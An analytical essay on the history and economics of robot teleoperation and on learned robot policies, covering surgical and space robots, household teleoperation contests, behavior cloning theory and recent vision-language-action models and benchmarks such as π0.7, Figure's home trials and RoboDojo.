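NASA was slow to act on this. Sheridan later said his group's results had "kind of scared NASA off" by suggesting that control from the ground would be hopelessly slow, which strengthened the case for sending astronauts. The Soviet Union drove a rover on the Moon from Earth in 1970, though slowly. In 1993 the German space agency operated a robot arm aboard the space shuttle from the ground despite a delay of six to seven seconds. Its operators used a simulated scene, updated from the robot's sensors, instead of live video. Mars rovers now do much of their driving with onboard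 navigation, but people on Earth still plan the arm's actions and send them as a sequence of commands.

Little of this autonomy was meant to save labor. Akin and colleagues pointed out that a manipulator's speed directly affects profit on Earth, whereas in space, handling is a small part of a mission's cost and avoiding damage matters far more than speed. A space agency can afford a team for each rover. We can therefore infer little from even a very autonomous rover about what the same autonomy would cost a business that has to keep its operator ratio high.

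### Surgery

Surgery has far more teleoperated work than the other three fields. On the da Vinci, the most common surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified 3D picture from inside the patient and moves two handles. Small jointed instruments copy the movements. *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (Intuitive, 2026) reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, had 11,710 of the machines in place by the end of June 2026, 12 percent more than a year before, and second-quarter procedures were up about 15 percent (Intuitive, 2026).

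The robot does effectively none of the steps in those operations autonomously. The surgeon controls every movement, as *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* notes. Other surgical robots are similar. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the robots that US regulators cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a five-level scale. About 86 percent were at level 1, where the surgeon keeps complete control, and 6 percent were at level 3, where the robot can perform a task under supervision. These are percentages of robot models, so a rarely used model counts as much as the da Vinci.

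Some surgery is already highly automated, though. *Surgery 4.0* gives three examples: lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone for an implant, and machines that aim radiation at a target in the brain. A doctor approves the plan and supervises while the machine carries it out. Planning works because bone keeps its shape, the skull holds the brain nearly still and the laser system holds the eye, whereas a gallbladder stretches and slides when an instrument touches it. None of these machines seems to have begun as a robot that surgeons controlled by hand, so this automation largely skipped teleoperation.

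The best-known attempt to automate soft-tissue surgery used a research version of the da Vinci. In *SRT-H*, a project led from Johns Hopkins University, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to do the clipping and cutting in a gallbladder removal. A duct and an artery connect the gallbladder to the body. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on each tube and cuts both tubes. The procedure takes 17 steps, including the moves back to the starting position.

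The policy has two levels. Every three seconds, the upper level uses recent camera images to produce an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. If something has gone wrong, it produces a correction instead, such as to move the right gripper away. The lower level turns the instruction and the images into about two seconds of movement. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research assistants without clinical jobs produced the training data by driving the robot through more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in total. The demonstrations included deliberate mistakes so that the policy would learn to recover from them.

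In the test, the robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders, none of which were in the training set. Eight trials are too few to establish a success rate. If the true rate were only 69 percent, eight successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Completing all 136 steps (17 on each of eight organs) is more impressive, because a robot that was 95 percent reliable per step and could not recover from errors would have about a one in a thousand chance of doing it. The robot made mistakes, such as missing its grasp, but corrected them, so the recovery training probably explains much of its success.

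Kim and colleagues call the result "step-level autonomy", and people still did a good deal of the work. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, reports that people loaded each new clip and changed the tools. It also reports that the robot was about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon. For the training recordings, someone first dissected the tissue to expose the two tubes, and a third arm held the organ in place. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 percent of the organs because their anatomy was unusual, which a hospital cannot do with its patients. The organs came from dead pigs, so nothing bled or moved with breathing.

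By September 2026 a learned policy had operated on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations by a surgeon on four rabbits. They used the recordings to train a policy that controlled two robot arms. The policy removed the appendix in three of four other rabbits, cutting with an electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm at the handover and the surgeon finished by hand. The policy was in control for 66 seconds in all. The surgeon placed the instruments and pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation, because the program meant to recognize the phase matched the surgeon's judgment only about a quarter of the time.

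Human operators are still well ahead of autonomous policies. In July 2026, surgeons removed gallbladders from live pigs by remotely operating humanoid robots (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*). The policy of 2025 did only one part of the operation, on a dead organ, with a purpose-built machine. Since a person can do the operation through a general-purpose robot body, the policy's shortcomings were mostly in perception and control.

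### Why people stayed at the controls

Several explanations are plausible for any one field, but some of them fail in another field that depends just as much on drivers.

High stakes seem to hold autonomy back mainly when nobody can check the plan before the machine starts. Errors can do serious harm in all four fields, but lasers cut corneas automatically even though a mistake can damage a patient's sight. Liability may also hold autonomy back in surgery, where Lee and colleagues found that regulation had not kept up with the robots' growing autonomy. It explains less at sea, where a pilot works the arms of a vehicle that inspects seabed welds, with no patient and few bystanders.

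A shortage of identical tasks is a good explanation for teleoperation at Fukushima, where no two obstacles in the reactors are alike. Gallbladder removal is difficult to automate because each operation differs a little from the last, even though US surgeons perform more than 700,000 a year. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) contrasts this variation with the fixed sequences of industrial automation.

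Missing data is a more recent obstacle. A da Vinci captures the surgeon's movements as a by-product, whereas hand-held surgery leaves only the video. Surgeons perform millions of robotic operations a year, but Hansen and colleagues describe large datasets for training surgical robots as "notably absent", and they had to make a special effort to collect their own 20 hours. Hours of teleoperation are therefore a poor leading indicator of autonomy unless someone keeps the recordings and makes them usable. Missing data also cannot explain why teleoperation persisted in the decades before about 2010, when engineers had no learning methods that could have made much use of such data.

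The cost of operators is an explanation that fits all four fields better. The wage of an undersea robot's pilot is small compared with the cost of the ship above it. Intuitive's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was roughly $3,000 for each operation on its machines, and the surgeon would have to attend even if software did the clipping. Automating a step would save one person some minutes, and whoever paid for it would take on a new risk.

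Minsky blamed the habit of redesigning the task to suit a poor hand, which is what space engineers planned to do. The Hubble telescope's design had 23 units that astronauts could replace whole, and Akin and colleagues expected later satellites to suit mechanical arms in the same way. Surgery tests Minsky's diagnosis because nobody can redesign the patient. Intuitive had to build good instruments instead, and surgeons have used them on more than 20 million people, but the surgeons still make every movement themselves. Better hands were evidently not enough to bring autonomy, which supports Moravec's emphasis on perception and control.

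These explanations carry over unevenly to ordinary workplaces:

| Explanation | Homes | Warehouses | Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few identical tasks | Strong; every kitchen and mess differs | Partial; the motions repeat but the goods change | Weak on fixed lines, stronger in custom work |
| Costly errors | Mixed; a broken plate is cheap, a fire or an injured child is not | Mostly weak; a dropped parcel is cheap | Moderate; a fault can stop the line |
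| Operators cheap relative to equipment | Reversed | Usually reversed | Depends on the cost of the line |
| Unrecorded data | Strong, and privacy makes it worse | Weaker; a company can record its own robots | Weaker, for the same reason |
| Liability | Strong; untrained people and children are nearby | Moderate; staff have training | Moderate; fences can keep people away |
| Redesigning the task | Weak; few people will rebuild a kitchen | Strong; standard bins and shelves | Strong; fixtures and feeders |

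The cost of operators matters most. A $20,000 home robot that lasts five years costs $4,000 a year, while a full-time remote operator earning just $5 an hour costs about $10,000 a year. A company that sells household labor therefore has a strong reason to get rid of the operator, a reason hospitals and oil companies never had. Progress in the four older fields was slow mostly without that incentive, so it is weak evidence of how fast robots will improve with it.

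The four fields are also a skewed sample. Except in surgery, people took up teleoperation because they could not safely or cheaply go to the work themselves, so even a slow, clumsy robot was worth having. A household robot has to compete with a person who is already in the home. Surgery is the closest to ordinary labor in this respect, because a surgeon can always operate without the robot. US surgeons used hand-held instruments for about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations between 2012 and 2019, according to figures that Yee and colleagues cite.

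A history of teleoperation also leaves out most of the jobs that were easy to automate, because they never needed a driver. Welding robots in car plants repeated programmed movements from the start, much as the eye lasers did. The machines that still have drivers do work that was hard to automate, so the nearly eighty years since Goertz's tongs probably overstate how long a typical manual job takes to automate. Household chores may not be typical, however. They are more like gallbladder surgery than welding car doors, because they vary from one home to the next and involve many soft or loose objects.

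## What robots can do when a person drives them

A surgeon can use a da Vinci surgical robot to remove a gallbladder but not to load a dishwasher, so evidence about ordinary manual work has to come from people driving more general robots through ordinary tasks. People who think household robots are close often cite such cases. They argue that if a robot can clean a room while a person controls it, its arms, hands and cameras are good enough for the job, and only the control program is missing.

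Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara made an early version of this argument in *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (2007). They inferred from teleoperation that computers with human-level intelligence could do "many useful and impressive tasks with today's robots". They added that most robots were slow and undependable even under human control, and took great effort to operate. A commenter in the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* went further, writing that if a cheap program could drive a robot as well as a practiced person can, making such robots would be wildly profitable and there would be billions of them within a few years. Others replied that affordable robots are fragile and slow, and that people are still cheaper for many jobs.

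The argument has four premises:

1. The task in the demonstration is a fair sample of the job.
2. The robot does the task fast enough to be useful.
3. The machine lasts long enough to repay its cost.
4. A program could get the same information as the operator.

### Filmed tasks and contests

The PR1, a two-armed robot on wheels that a Stanford group built in about 2008, is the best-known early case. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos of it cleaning up a room, unloading a dishwasher, bringing a beer and feeding someone, but gives no speeds or failure rates. According to Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics*, a person controlled the prototype remotely, and each arm could hold about 12 pounds. Springs carried the arms' weight, so the motors could be weak enough to be safe around people. The prototype cost $50,000. Kenneth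 Salisbury, who led the project, thought mass use could lower that to $10,000 to $15,000.

Mobile ALOHA, which another Stanford group presented in 2024, did more and cost less. With a person in control, it vacuumed, made coffee, emptied a dishwasher, did laundry, made a bed and cooked a meal. It had simple two-finger grippers and no sense of touch. Its parts cost about $30,000, or about $20,000 without the operator's equipment. The films show that such grippers can do these chores, but not how often they succeed or how well they handle a greasy pan or a wedged glass.

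Contests are better evidence on that point because the organizers choose the tasks. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015, run by the US military's research agency, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks modeled on a nuclear disaster, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The organizers degraded the link between robot and operator. Robohub reported that 23 teams competed and 10 scored more than half the points. Three completed all eight tasks, in 44, 50 and 55 minutes, according to Scientific American.

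*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that laboratories had filmed many convincing robot performances, but most robots did poorly and often fell when the researchers did not control the test. Even the winning team had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with.

Atkeson and colleagues found that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Operators typically pointed out objects in the images, and software handled balance and planned the walking. This is closer to supervisory control than to teleoperation, but it is still evidence about the hardware, since the robot's body did the work either way. It is weak evidence about robot hands, because the most complicated manipulation was picking up a drill, according to Tedrake, who led MIT's team.

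The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million contest whose final took place in 2022, required more hand work and less walking. Judges drove the robots after 45 minutes of training and could see and hear the course only through the robot. In *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems*, Behnke, Adams and Locke (2023) report how often the 12 best teams completed each task: 100 percent for activating a switch, 71 percent for placing a heavy canister in its slot, 42 percent for removing a screw with a power drill, and 25 percent for finding and retrieving a rough stone by touch. Some runs ended before the robot reached the last tasks. Counting only attempts, the success rates were 67 percent for the drill and 60 percent for the stone.

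### How slow teleoperation is

Few experiments time the same task by teleoperation and by hand. The most useful one for housework is by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*. They chose ten tasks, including folding a towel, pouring water, opening a box and scooping rice, and ran each one 40 times by hand and 40 times with each of four control systems. Adding up the average times for all ten tasks gives an overall time ratio for each system:

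| Control | Overall time ratio | Range across tasks | Successes in 400 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 1 | 1 | 397 |
| Virtual-reality interface | 10.7 | 5.8 to 17.3 | 309 |
| Matching input arm, no force feedback (GELLO) | 8.0 | 4.7 to 12.2 | 328 |
| Matching input arm with force feedback (FACTR) | 7.2 | 4.4 to 10.1 | 360 |
| Input arm with learned guidance | 6.2 | 3.7 to 9.2 | 394 |

These ratios are probably too low, because the times leave out failed attempts and the bare-handed people were in no hurry, taking an average of 19 seconds to pick up a spoon.

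*A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller penalty on an eye-surgery simulator. Sixteen people, from novices to surgeons, steered the same instrument to five targets by hand and through a robot. Everyone reached every target both ways without injuring the simulated eye, but teleoperation took three times as long. The participants were still getting faster after four practice trials. Some of the difference also came from the designers' choice to cap the robot's speed.

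The XPRIZE winner, a German team called NimbRo, averaged 35 seconds per task. Behnke and colleagues call this "not much slower" than a person would be, but they don't give times for a person on the same course, and Behnke led the winning team. *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023), the team's own account, shows that NimbRo spent 91 of the run's 350 seconds hearing and confirming instructions, which would take about as long in person. Using the drill took 64 seconds.

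### Breakdowns

The evidence is weakest for the premise that the machine lasts. Several DARPA teams used Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics. Atkeson and colleagues report that their Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and that its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. Tedrake said his team had many good robotic hands to try, but they all broke in hard testing. The team competed with claws instead.

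Seven years later, reliability was still a problem at the XPRIZE. In 32 percent of test runs, it took a long time to get the robot moving, most often because of network faults. A NASA humanoid was also unreliable in a bomb-disposal exercise. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports that it succeeded in 19 of 33 timed runs, fell in 10 and got its legs into a position it couldn't recover from in the other four.

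All of these were prototypes. With the da Vinci, engineers have shown that they can make precise remote hands durable at a price hospitals will pay. Nobody has shown the same for a $20,000 household robot. A film of a few minutes or a weekend contest is too short to test durability.

### What the operator sees and feels

In both contests, the operators had only the data from the robot's sensors, which a program could also have had. Mobile ALOHA is weaker evidence because its operator stood behind the robot, attached to its base, and looked directly at the work. A person can judge depth and look around obstacles in ways that fixed cameras cannot, although policies trained on the robot's recordings later managed some chores using only its cameras.

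A program also has to make sense of the data. Tedrake described his robot's laser scan of a pile of boards as a mess of points that would be extremely hard for software to interpret. One or two clicks from a person, marking where a board lay, made the problem fairly simple. In 2015 the robot's hardware was adequate for this task, since its sensors had captured enough information, but its software still needed a person to recognize the boards.

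Operators most often lack information about touch. In the household tests by Zhou and colleagues, operators with force feedback were faster on nine of ten tasks than those using a similar input arm without it. They took 9 percent less time overall, and their failure rate was 10 percent instead of 18 percent. Force feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because the system that provided it also offset the weight of the input arm. But it plausibly helped, since operators without it often pushed the robot into things hard enough to trigger an emergency stop.

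At the XPRIZE, operators needed some form of touch to find the heavy canister and the rough stone. NimbRo's method for the stone made information about its texture available to a program before the operator felt anything. Microphones in a robot fingertip recorded the scrape of the stone, and a neural network classified each short piece of sound as rough or smooth. A small motor then vibrated against the operator's finger.

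Teleoperators do not always need touch feedback. In *Telemanipulation with Chopsticks* (2020), people picked up small objects with chopsticks, both by hand and by controlling a robot arm without touch feedback. Using the robot took longer and was harder and less comfortable for most objects, but it had a higher success rate for three of the five. One likely reason is that the robot held the chopsticks steadily.

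If a robot has touch sensors but the operator can't feel their readings, a program could do better than the operator. If the robot has no such sensors, the program lacks that information too. Tedrake's team tried every touch sensor it could get and found them all too fragile, so the hardware caused some of the handicap in 2015.

### The value of a slow robot that sometimes fails

Suppose a person drives a household robot, which takes four times as long as someone working by hand and fails one task in twenty. A program then replaces the driver and does exactly as well. A family gives the robot six chores a day that would each take a person 10 minutes, and values the work at $20 an hour.

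The robot needs four hours a day. In a year it completes about 2,080 of 2,190 chores, and that work is worth about $6,900. If the robot costs $20,000 and lasts five years, it costs $4,000 a year, so the family gains about $2,900 a year. The other 110 chores go wrong, and if those failures cost more than about $27 each on average, the family loses money. Most failures, such as a dropped sock, cost nothing, but one flooded kitchen could cost more than the robot saves in a year.

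Breakdowns matter as much. The robot runs for 1,460 hours a year. Even if its failed chores cost nothing, at $200 per repair it has to run for about 100 hours between breakdowns to break even.

The same robot loses money when a person drives it. A driver working four hours a day at only $5 an hour costs $7,300 a year, which is more than the chores are worth even before the family pays for the machine. The lack of a market for fully teleoperated housework is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is bad, since the same robot could be moderately valuable without a driver.

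A time ratio of four also matters less than it seems. At home, the robot only has to finish by evening. A business could buy four robots for each worker, at $16,000 a year, if the work can be divided and there is room for them. But at the ratios Zhou and colleagues measured, an hour of chores would take the robot 6 to 11 hours, so it would struggle to keep up with a large family's housework.

### Good and bad results are not equally informative

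An operator's performance is only a lower bound on what the hardware can do, because the interface can limit the operator. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), participants moving rocks with a robot arm took about 48 seconds per rock with a joystick, but 18 seconds when they used their gaze to guide a partly automatic system. Most of the time saved was in grasping. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) found that replacing a joystick with a touchscreen cut the median time for a task from 5.4 minutes to 2.5.

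Waiting accounts for much of the rest. In the NASA humanoid's best run, which took just under 27 minutes, the robot stood still half the time, waiting for its operator. A program that made the same movements without pausing would have finished in under 14 minutes. Zhou and colleagues tested learned guidance that nudged the operator's input arm away from movements that tended to end in failure. Operators using it failed in only 6 of 400 trials, which is further evidence that unaided operators don't reach the limits of the hardware.

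A fall can also result from operator error rather than a limit of the hardware. Atkeson and colleagues found that operators on all of the top six DARPA teams had made major errors, and found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast. MIT's robot fell out of its car and broke an arm because the operators forgot to switch off the driving program. The second-place team's robot fell twice on its first run and completed all eight tasks on its next, according to Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Its first run therefore understated what the hardware could do.

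Some of a teleoperated robot's limits come from the robot itself rather than the interface. *A Continuous Teleoperation Subspace with Empirical and Algorithmic Mapping Algorithms* (2019) describes a system with a delay of about 735 milliseconds. Most of that delay came from the robot's own firmware, between receiving a command and starting to move, so it would have affected a program too. Teleoperated performance is also not always a lower bound on what the robot can do. If the operator could see more than the cameras did, or an assistant kept repairing the robot off screen, the demonstration overstates what the robot could do without those advantages.

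### Implications for timelines

Arms and grippers that cost tens of thousands of dollars can do many light household chores, slowly, when something intelligent controls them. This mostly rules out hardware as an obstacle to those chores, but durability and touch are still open problems, and the hardware remains unproven for chores that no operator has managed.

None of this shows when software could replace the person driving. Stanford Engineering quoted Salisbury as expecting people to go gradually from controlling such robots to supervising them, and as saying it would be "a while" before anyone could tell a robot to do the dishes. By 2013 the PR1's successor, the PR2, could fetch a cup of coffee from another floor. *The Challenge at Hand* (Stanford Magazine, 2014) reported that a PR2 at Berkeley could copy a knot a person had shown it, provided the rope was within two inches of its original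 position. Both tasks were far narrower than cleaning up a room. Someone who watched the PR1 videos in 2008 could reasonably have concluded that the hardware was nearly good enough for tidying, but would have been wrong to conclude that autonomous tidying was a few years away.

In 2015, the robot that came second, from the Florida institute IHMC, took 50 minutes to complete the eight DARPA tasks with people directing it. About a decade later, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the institute's humanoids can open a door and walk through it automatically in under 20 seconds. An expert can program the robots for a new kind of door with less than two hours of work. The robots are also new, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better software and how much from better hardware.

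A forecaster can still use teleoperation to decide which dates matter. A robot can do a chore autonomously only once both its hardware and its software are ready, so the forecast should be for the later of the two dates. Brooks expected dexterous hands no earlier than 2030, but a teleoperated Mobile ALOHA has already made a bed with two-finger grippers, so bed-making does not have to wait for such hands. The date for that chore depends on software, durability and price. Work that requires fingers may still have to wait for better hands.

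## Robots that learn from human demonstrations: methods and results

Most of the software that could replace a robot's operator now learns from recordings of operators at work. In tests by their makers, the best of these programs in 2026, called policies, often succeed in more than 90 percent of attempts at tasks they have trained on. In a test of three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, the success rate was 56 percent. On a set of harder tasks that university researchers chose, the best of ten policies managed 13 percent on real robots, while operators driving the same robots managed 100 percent.

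### How behavior cloning works

A demonstration is a list of pairs, recorded many times a second, that match an observation with the action the operator commanded at that moment. The observation includes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and usually an instruction in words. For *RoboDojo*, a benchmark for robot policies (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks on real robots, at 25 frames a second. The recordings total about 1.6 million frames from just under 18 hours of teleoperation.

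The policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest version of behavior cloning, training looks for the weights that minimize

loss = average over all recorded pairs of (policy's action − operator's action)²

The training program feeds the network a batch of recorded observations, measures how far its outputs are from the operator's actions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process many thousands of times. No robot moves during training. Afterward, the policy receives a live observation and outputs an action, the motors carry it out, and the cameras supply the next observation.

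A policy that learns to fold towels from demonstrations is trained only to match what operators did next in similar views. The loss doesn't depend on whether the towel ends up folded, so the policy has no direct measure of whether the job is going well.

### Why small errors build up

Covariate shift, the mismatch between the recorded demonstrations and what the robot encounters in use, gets worse as a task goes on because the policy's actions determine the next camera images. If the gripper lands a centimeter too far to the left, the next image differs slightly from anything in the recordings, the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts further from the situations it was trained on.

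Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the policy makes an error at any one step in situations like those in the recordings, and let T be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, one error takes the robot somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step goes wrong too. An error at the start then spoils all T steps, and an error halfway through spoils half of them. Adding up these possibilities gives roughly εT²/2 bad steps on average, and Ross and Bagnell proved that the extra cost of using the policy instead of the expert is at most

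εT²

so it can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the policy errs once in 10,000 steps. In the worst case, a task of 1,000 steps has about 48 bad steps on average and a task of 2,000 steps has about 187, almost four times as many. Many robots take 50 steps a second, so 2,000 steps is only 40 seconds of work.

If the robot instead returns to a familiar situation within about k steps of each error, the average number of bad steps is only about εkT, which grows in proportion to the task's length. The usual way to achieve this is to collect corrections. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a procedure in which the policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reached, and engineers add these pairs to the training set and train again. With a real robot, an operator can take over when something goes wrong, and the recording of the correction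 becomes training data. *π0.7* (2026), which describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, lists such interventions among the policy's data sources. The researchers who automated part of a gallbladder removal recorded deliberate mistakes for the same reason.

### Chunks, noise and language

Most recent policies also output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. The π0.7 policy outputs 50 actions at a time, or one second of movement on most of its robots, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before the policy computes a new chunk. A 1,000-step task then involves 40 to 67 decisions, which leaves fewer opportunities for errors to compound. However, the robot moves for up to half a second based on an old picture, so it may react too late if a glass starts to slip.

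The squared-error loss can also fail when operators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the output with the smallest average error is the midpoint, and the robot hits the cup. Diffusion and flow policies avoid this. During training, the program mixes random noise into the recorded actions, and the network learns how to turn the noisy version back into the original. In use, the network starts from pure noise and refines it in several small steps (five, for π0.7) into a movement that an operator might have made. Depending on the starting noise, the robot may reach around the left or the right of the cup, but it seldom takes the middle route. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, credit diffusion policies with making it practical to learn control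 from camera images with a realistic number of human demonstrations.

To build a vision-language-action model, engineers take a model that has already learned general knowledge from images and text on the web and train it further on robot recordings. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares Google's RT-2, an early model of this kind from July 2023, to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Early versions generated movements as they did text, one token at a time. OpenVLA used seven tokens per step: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Newer models attach a smaller network that generates the movement by diffusion or flow.

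Some designs run the two parts at different speeds. In *Helix*, a system from the humanoid robot maker Figure, a slow model interprets the scene and the instruction while a fast one outputs 200 actions a second. Its successor, which Figure describes in *Introducing Helix 02*, controls the legs as well as the arms and uses cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. Below both networks is a controller that Figure trained entirely in simulation.

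The web mostly supplies knowledge of what things are. This knowledge can help a robot find "the object I would use to eat soup", an instruction from the π0.7 tests, but web pages contain little information about how hard to press on a cucumber while peeling it. The two kinds of knowledge can also conflict. Stulp and colleagues report that training the whole model on movements can make it worse at following instructions, and several of Physical Intelligence's designs protect the language part of the model from this effect.

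### From single tasks to general policies

In 2023, robots that learned from demonstrations achieved impressive results on narrow tasks. After about 10 minutes of demonstrations per task, ALOHA, a low-cost pair of teleoperated arms from Stanford, could open a small condiment cup and slot a battery into a device in 80 to 90 percent of trials. Each policy did one task at one table. When Chen and colleagues trained the same method on their own simulated tasks in 2026, it succeeded in 0.3 percent of trials, so a success rate means little without a description of the test.

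From 2024 onward, companies trained single policies on many tasks and many robots. Physical Intelligence released its first, π0, in October 2024. Google DeepMind followed in March 2025 with Gemini Robotics. After further training on thousands of demonstrations of each of six long tasks, such as packing a lunch box, Gemini Robotics had an average success rate of 79 percent on them.

The next difficulty was getting robots to work in unfamiliar rooms. Physical Intelligence noted in April 2025 that even the impressive demonstrations of recent years typically took place in the room where the robot had trained or one much like it. The company's π0.5 model, released that month, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes, though the company called it far from perfect.

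π0.7, from April 2026, is the most thoroughly documented of the series. All its robots have simple two-finger grippers. The engineers trained it on good and bad recordings together, with a label on each for speed, quality and mistakes. In use, they request top quality, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings. The labels matter. When the team trained on more and more shirt-folding data of declining quality, the labeled version kept improving while the unlabeled one could get worse.

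On tasks in its training data, such as making espresso and folding laundry, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, it succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time. The team also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, using sequences of three to six instructions. The score for that test was the share of instructions the robot followed, which is a more generous measure than the share of jobs it finished.

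One experiment compared π0.7 with ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience teleoperating robots, at folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The team had no recordings of laundry folding on these arms, so the task was new to π0.7, and it was new to the operators too. π0.7 succeeded 80 percent of the time, and the operators 80.6 percent. This is a striking result for the software, but the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

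Unfamiliar jobs with several stages are harder. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that when the robot was asked to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained a higher-level policy on those spoken instructions, and the robot did the job by itself about as well as it had with live coaching. Nobody had to teleoperate the arms to teach it the task. The company later searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, so the task was unfamiliar only in the sense that nobody had deliberately collected data for it.

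### Figure's test in 30 homes

In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco area to test whether a robot policy would work in unfamiliar homes. It gave its humanoids three chores: picking up 13 to 15 toys, making a bed and folding towels into a basket. According to a Chinese news report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot passed only if it finished the whole chore without a safety intervention by a person. Figure had trained the policy, Helix 2.5, on these three chores in other places, but it collected no data in the 30 homes and used toys, towels and bedding that were absent from the chore recordings.

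The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 blind-scored trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way if every trial were independent, but it is somewhat wider because 14 trials in the same home have a lot in common.

A policy with the same design, trained on the same chore data but without Figure's pretraining on recordings of human behavior, succeeded 9 percent of the time. That policy started from random weights, whereas most vision-language-action models start from a model already trained on web data. The gap between 9 percent and the pretrained policy's 56 percent therefore probably overstates the advantage of Figure's pretraining over the usual approach.

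智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that tidying took about a minute and a half in Figure's videos, and that when the robot missed its last grasp, it tried again from another angle. Four towels took more than five minutes. If a person needs 10 seconds per towel, the robot took more than seven times as long, about the same slowdown as when people teleoperated robots through household tasks in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

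### The RoboDojo benchmark

Physical Intelligence and Figure chose their own tasks and ran their own tests. RoboDojo is a useful check because a nonprofit maintains it without commercial funding, and every policy gets the same training data and tests. Chen and colleagues used it to test 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and ten of those policies on 18 real tasks, including hanging mugs, plugging in a charger and packing a backpack. Before each real trial, testers matched the objects' positions to a stored image. Three evaluators then scored the trial without knowing which policy had controlled the robot.

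| | Best policy | Expert human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 42 tasks | 8.8% | 76.0% |
| Real robots, 18 tasks | 12.8% | 100% |

π0.5 was the best policy on the real robots, completing 23 of 180 trials. It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but failed every attempt at hanging mugs. Human operators always succeeded with the same arms and grippers, so hardware was not the obstacle on these tasks. The operators may have had a better view than the robot's cameras provided, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

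The policies did much worse in new surroundings. When the testers varied the background, lighting, objects and clutter on 12 of the simulated tasks, the overall leader's average score on those tasks, which gives credit for partial progress, dropped from 22 out of 100 to less than 2. Another policy, whose training emphasized the positions of objects in space, dropped from 21 to 7.

The field can report both 13 percent and more than 90 percent because RoboDojo's designers picked tasks to expose weaknesses and provided only about an hour of real demonstrations for each, whereas companies can keep collecting data until a task works. The benchmark's July 2026 results also do not include π0.7 or Helix 2.5. RoboDojo probably understates what the best companies can do on a task they have prepared for. It is a better guide to what happens when someone buys a general policy and records just 100 demonstrations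 of a difficult job.

### Reinforcement learning after demonstrations

A policy trained only to copy demonstrations does not learn from its own failures. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task repeatedly, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. This also addresses the drift that Ross and Bagnell described, because the robot practices in the situations its own mistakes create. Physical Intelligence used the method in November 2025 to train specialist policies for laundry, espresso and box folding. π0.7 then trained on recordings of those specialists, matched their success rates and completed more laundry and boxes per hour than they did.

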